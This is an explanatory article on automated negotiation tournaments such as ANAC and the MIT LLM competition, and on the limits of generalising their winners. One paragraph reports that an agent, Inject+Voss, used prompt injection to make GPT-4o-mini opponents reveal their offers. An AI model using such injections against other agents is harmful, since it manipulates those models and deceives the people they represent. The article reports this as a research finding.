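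The agents averaged 0.426 across 14 new scenarios, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had fitted their designs too closely to those scenarios.

The five leaders and the baseline then played against one another. Elo ratings are relative to the field, so only the order is comparable between the two phases:

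| Agent | First phase | Final |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1588 (1st of 26) | 1433 (6th of 6) |
| Fluffyagent | 1577 (2nd) | 1538 (2nd) |
| Super_agent | 1566 (3rd) | 1476 (4th) |
| Taehun_cgcal | 1564 (4th) | 1561 (1st) |
| Loss aversion agent | 1562 (5th) | 1533 (3rd) |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 (16th) | 1459 (5th) |

MegaMind chose among several "expert" personalities to counter the players it met. This put it first in the initial phase but last in the final, or fourth if ranked by the previous section's voting rules instead of Elo. The winner, Taehun_cgcal, looked for common ground with the other players while tracking its own expected profit.

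MegaMind's first-phase lead over Taehun_cgcal was a small one of 24 Elo points, which predicts a score of 53% in a direct match. In the final, MegaMind was 128 points behind, which predicts 32%. Its new partners probably explain some of this fall, but the experiment did not isolate their effect, and the organisers warn that Elo can be unstable when agents are close.

### What language models add to the problem

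The same language model can act as a competitor or a conceder, depending on a few words in its prompt, so changing the prompt can produce a different opponent. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) assigned personalities to models in a buying and selling game. Sellers with a competitive or cunning personality got high prices from altruistic or cooperative buyers, and prices fell sharply when the personalities were swapped.

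The form of communication also affects how agents divide the gains. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. For Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, the same change favoured the seller. The discount factors in the prompt had a much larger effect, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the division. Both agents knew these factors, so the effect is partly an ordinary difference between bargaining problems. But a user can also give an agent a discount factor that doesn't match the user's actual loss from delay.

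One of the agents that claimed the most value in the MIT competition, Inject+Voss, used a prompt injection, which is text designed to override another model's instructions. The agent got opponents to reveal what they would offer, then challenged any worse proposal. Every opponent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so a weakness in that model could affect all of them, and the same attack might fail against a different model. Even against these opponents, the agent ranked lower overall because the scoring also counted opponents' impressions of it, on which it was in the bottom 12%.

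Shared training can reduce the variety in a pool, even one with many entries. Every entrant in the MIT competition used the same model, and Concordia's entrants also shared one. Different models from the same company may also behave alike, though not always. In Liang and Xu's self-play tests, OpenAI's three models divided the profit almost identically, although similar averages do not prove that they negotiated in the same way. Alibaba's three models differed by up to 39 percentage points.

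Finally, companies replace their models often. Zhu and colleagues added new models to their pool during their study, and Concordia's organisers changed the evaluation model mid-contest, which disrupted the teams' comparisons with earlier scores. Researchers could rerun Axelrod's second tournament four decades later because its programs had survived. But if a company withdraws a model without ever releasing its weights, outside researchers cannot recreate a pool that included it.

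## How far can one tournament's result be generalised?

A tournament is an experiment on particular agents, scenarios and rules. Its result is a good guide to other settings only if they have similar opponents, scenarios and rules, and organisers seldom design tournaments to be representative.

### Who enters and who is excluded

Entrants write their agents for the announced rules, and many come from the same few institutions. Of the 19 agents Renting lists for the 2022 league, six came from Bar-Ilan University and six from the College of Management Academic Studies. ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025) lists 18 entrants, 11 of them from Bar-Ilan or the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology. Many of these were probably student teams, and teams that share a course may share ideas about how to bargain.

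The rules prevent only the most direct links between entrants. The 2026 rules require teams to develop their agents independently, and nobody may co-author more than three agents. The 2011 rules banned agents designed to help a specific other agent, a tactic that Baarslag and colleagues connect with collusion in prisoner's dilemma competitions in 2004 and 2005.

Some pools of opponents are also very small. *Comparison of some Negotiation Algorithms using a Tournament-Based Approach*, by Henderson, Crouch and colleagues, reports a tournament in which seven algorithms negotiated over car hire and one did better than the rest. But two of its six rivals, one that made random offers and one that accepted the first offer it received, were there only as a minimum standard.

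Qualifying rounds then remove some of the entrants. In 2011, an agent called GYRL missed the final by 0.007. In 2025, the order in the final was very different from the order in the qualifying round, as Florijn, Mohammad and Baarslag (2025) report in *Automated Negotiation League 2025*. Six of the twelve finalists were:

| Agent | Qualifying round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| SAC Agent | 1st | Joint 1st |
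| ProbaBot | 2nd | 8th |
| RUFL | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| KDY | 4th | 10th |
| UFunAtAgent | 11th | 3rd |
| Wagent | 12th | 5th |

Over all twelve, the correlation between the two rankings was only about 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The smaller field, different scenarios or revised code may each have caused some of these changes. UFunAtAgent, which won a prize, would have missed a final with only ten places.

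Organisers also exclude agents for reasons unrelated to bargaining. In ANAC (2026), 78 of the 102 agents submitted across all leagues qualified. On the main league's leaderboard that year, an agent called Snake was third of about 40, but the organisers excluded it from the official competition for breaking a naming rule. They excluded the agent in 12th place because its team had submitted neither a report nor a description.

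Publishing the excluded agents' results would help, because anyone could then recalculate the ranking with those agents included. Renting's analysis of every possible group of entrants did this for 2022, but it covered only submitted agents.

### Where the scenarios come from

Baarslag and colleagues found that letting entrants write the scenarios in 2011 favoured tough strategies. Most teams submitted small, cooperative scenarios, and few included discounting, presumably because such scenarios are easier to design. When both sides can easily get a high utility, an agent risks less by refusing to concede.

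A more obvious worry is that teams would write scenarios to suit their own agents. The rules banned agents from recognising particular scenarios, and the finalists had to supply new ones after the qualifying round. The results show no sign that agents had an advantage in their own teams' scenarios. None of the eight finalists scored highest in the scenario its team wrote. HardHeaded and ValueModelAgent came second in theirs, and BRAMAgent came last in its own.

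The 2022 league used randomly generated scenarios instead. For each party, the program drew the issue weights so that every set of weights adding up to 1 was equally likely. It drew the option scores in a similar way and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

This removes the entrants' influence, and because no scenario appears twice, nobody can prepare for a particular one. But random scenarios may be unrealistic. A buyer and a seller normally want opposite things on price, and this procedure does not build in that conflict. Renting does not establish how the generated scenarios compare with real negotiations. Scenarios based on records of real deals would better test an agent meant for one kind of market.

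### What a confidence interval covers

Baarslag and colleagues reported a 2011 score of 0.749 for HardHeaded, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.752. Gahboninho's interval ran from 0.738 to 0.742. The intervals don't overlap, but that doesn't necessarily settle which agent was better.

The intervals measure only how much the scores varied when the researchers ran the same tournament thirty times. Some agents make random choices, and real-time deadlines add further variation. More runs would reduce this uncertainty. The official final, which had only three runs, ranked BRAMAgent fourth. After thirty runs, BRAMAgent was sixth, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from those of three other agents.

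All thirty runs used the same eight agents and the same eight scenarios. Running the tournament 3,000 times would make the confidence intervals ten times narrower without adding any evidence about other opponents or other bargaining problems.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of scenarios matters. HardHeaded's lead over Gahboninho ranged from 0.146 in Camera to −0.061 in Laptop. Its average was 0.009, with a standard deviation of 0.070. If the eight scenarios were a random sample from a larger set, the 95% interval for the average lead in that set would be

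$$0.009 \pm 2.36 \times \frac{0.070}{\sqrt{8}} = 0.009 \pm 0.058$$

HardHeaded could therefore be anywhere from 0.049 behind to 0.067 ahead. The same calculation over the six opponents that both agents faced puts Gahboninho ahead by 0.011, give or take 0.029. These figures are only a guide, because neither the scenarios nor the opponents were really a random sample, but they suggest that the 2011 final was too small to establish which agent would do better in general.

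Renting's negotiations used thousands of random scenarios, so his margins of error also include the variation between scenarios, at least for those this program would generate. They do not include uncertainty about which agents might have entered. The 2025 results don't include it either, because the organisers ran that final more than 1,400 times, twice over, but always with the same twelve agents.

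### Clocks, computers and bugs

When a deadline is set in real time, results depend partly on computing speed. Baarslag and colleagues doubted that the tens of thousands of offers in a 2011 session were realistic, since network delays would slow real negotiations. They suggested a minimum delay between offers.

Renting warns that the computer's speed also affected the results in 2022, and the agents differed greatly in speed. In his rerun, GEAAgent averaged 31 offers per negotiation, the fewest of any agent, and DreamTeam109Agent averaged 4,733, the most. MiCRO can concede little in a negotiation with only 31 offers.

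Real-time deadlines also make testing slow. The 2011 qualifying round took 16,524 negotiations of up to three minutes each, or up to 826 hours of computing. The organisers spread this over five computers and repeated the round only three times.

In 2026, ANAC removed much of the dependence on speed by setting a known number of rounds. But an agent that knows which round is the last can plan to exploit it, so Henderson and colleagues kept their limit secret. Running the same tournament with a known deadline and again with a secret one would show whether the winner depends on that choice.

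Bugs are harder to rule out. ANAC now test-runs every agent when a team uploads it, which catches programs that crash. But a faulty agent may run without crashing and still fail to reach agreement, as LuckyAgent2022 did in most of its negotiations, and this can look like a deliberately tough strategy. When an agent does unusually badly, organisers can ask its team to check the code, and they can then recalculate the results with and without that agent.

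### Reusing old agents and scenarios

ANAC publishes its agents and scenarios so that researchers can test new ideas on them. The more often designers use the same material, the more likely they are to fit their agents to it. HardHeaded's team tuned the agent's concession curve on sample scenarios and data available before the 2011 competition. Entrants in 2026 could upload new versions until the deadline and see how each ranked, so they could also tune their agents to current rivals.

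Researchers also change the ANAC task when they reuse its domains. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) tests a learning method called NegUCB on 50 ANAC domains. The opponent is a simplified agent that proposes outcomes at random from among its own best, and a method counts as more effective if it reaches a deal in fewer steps. In six domains, neither of the two algorithms compared reached a deal within 50 rounds, and the published chart omits those six. The omission favours neither algorithm, but it hides the fact that both failed in 12% of the domains. The comparison may be fair, but good results in it are not evidence that NegUCB would do well in ANAC.

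One remedy is to keep some opponents and scenarios hidden until the design is final, as a competition does.

### Why champions of different years are hard to compare

The task of ANAC's main league has changed repeatedly:

| Year | What was new or distinctive |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Deals could lose value over time |
| 2012 | Agents had reservation values |
| 2013 | Agents could learn between negotiations, but opponents were anonymous |
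| 2014 | Very large scenarios with non-additive preferences |
| 2015–2018 | More than two parties; in 2017 and 2018, agents could learn from six repetitions of one negotiation |
| 2019–2020 | Two parties again, with agents knowing only part of their own preferences |
| 2021–2022 | Agents could learn about named opponents |
| 2025 | One agent made a series of linked deals |
| 2026 | Agents earned points for misleading their opponents |

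A strategy that is good at one of these tasks may be bad at another. Florijn and colleagues illustrate the 2025 task with Claire, who wants to have dinner with two friends on separate evenings. A single dinner has a utility of 0.7 on Tuesday, 0.5 on Monday and 0.4 on Wednesday. Dinners on both Monday and Wednesday are worth 0.9, but any other pair is worth only 0.3. An agent that gets the best possible deal from the first friend picks Tuesday and ends with 0.7 at most. To get 0.9, it has to settle for Monday and plan ahead for the second conversation.

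In 2026, an agent's score had two parts. The first was its advantage from the deal, meaning its gain over its reservation value as a share of the largest gain possible. The second was a share of one extra point, which the two agents divided according to how well each had worked out the other's preferences. If $\tau_A$ measures the accuracy of agent A's estimate from 0 to 1, and $\tau_B$ that of agent B's, A's score was

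$$\text{advantage}_A + \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A + \tau_B}$$

If B gets the better deal, with an advantage of 0.7 to A's 0.5, but A's estimate has an accuracy of 0.8 and B's only 0.2, then A scores 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 and B scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Under these rules, MiCRO would get no points for accuracy because it has no opponent model. ChargingBoul could not use its records of earlier meetings because the rules banned agents from storing information between negotiations.

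Tournaments are easier to compare when the rules stay the same, as they did in the supply-chain league between 2024 and 2025. Aydoğan and colleagues report how the 2024 winners did against the new entrants in the 2025 competition. In the simpler track, the 2024 winner had the highest score, 1.0915, compared with 1.0896 for the best new agent. In the other track, only one new agent beat the 2024 winner, by 1.009 to 0.992.

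Until then, every finalist since 2020 had outperformed the previous year's winner. This is evidence of progress, but the new teams could read the old winner's code and design against it. A fairer comparison would also include opponents that neither generation of designers had seen.

### Negotiating with people

A strategy that succeeds against software may not succeed against people. Baarslag and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents designed to face other agents did not necessarily do well against humans, and they expected the same of the 2011 entrants. Those agents ignored emotions and culture, and many relied on exchanging far more offers than a person would tolerate. In a review of the first six competitions, Baarslag and colleagues conclude that agents do not benefit from being too nice in automated negotiation, where human emotions play no part. This may not hold against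 a human opponent, who can take offence and walk away.

ANAC has begun to test agents with people. In a pilot competition at a 2025 conference, participants negotiated with agents 1,456 times, over matters such as groceries and tools for surviving on an island. A full human-agent league followed in 2026, with written messages alongside the offers. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) reports that agents first faced language models imitating people with various personalities, and that the organisers selected some of the agents to negotiate with people recruited online.

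If the models imitated people badly, the first stage could remove an agent that real people would have responded to well. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reports separate winners in the league for the agents' own gains and for how people rated them.

These agents were built to negotiate with people, so their results do not show how the main league's champions would do against human opponents. For now, the champions' wins against software are weak evidence of that. Entering them in the human league, with a simple way to express their offers in words, would test this directly.

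### What tournaments do well

Despite these problems, a tournament is usually a better test than an experiment in which a new agent's designers also choose its opponents. Tournament entrants want to win, and they may find weaknesses that the agent's designers never considered. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues, who criticise the simplicity of some ANAC scenarios, still credit the competition with making experiments easier to reproduce and compare.

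Others can also use the published material to check the conclusions. After the 2011 competition, Baarslag and colleagues released the agents, scenarios and results so that anyone could rerun it. De Jonge could show that MiCRO matched or beat former champions only because the champions' code was public, and Renting needed the 2022 agents to find out how often a different set of entrants would have changed the winner. Much of the evidence against treating a winner as the best strategy comes from tournaments themselves.

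### Questions to ask about a claimed win

- Who wrote the opponents, and which entrants did the organisers exclude?
- Who chose the scenarios, and would removing one or two change the winner?
- Does the margin of error cover different scenarios and opponents, or only repeated runs?
- Could a faster computer, a different deadline or a repaired bug change the order?
- Had the designers already seen the opponents or scenarios?
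- Did the score reward what a user would want from the agent, against the kind of opponent the user expects?
- Are the code and the full payoff table public, including results for self-play?
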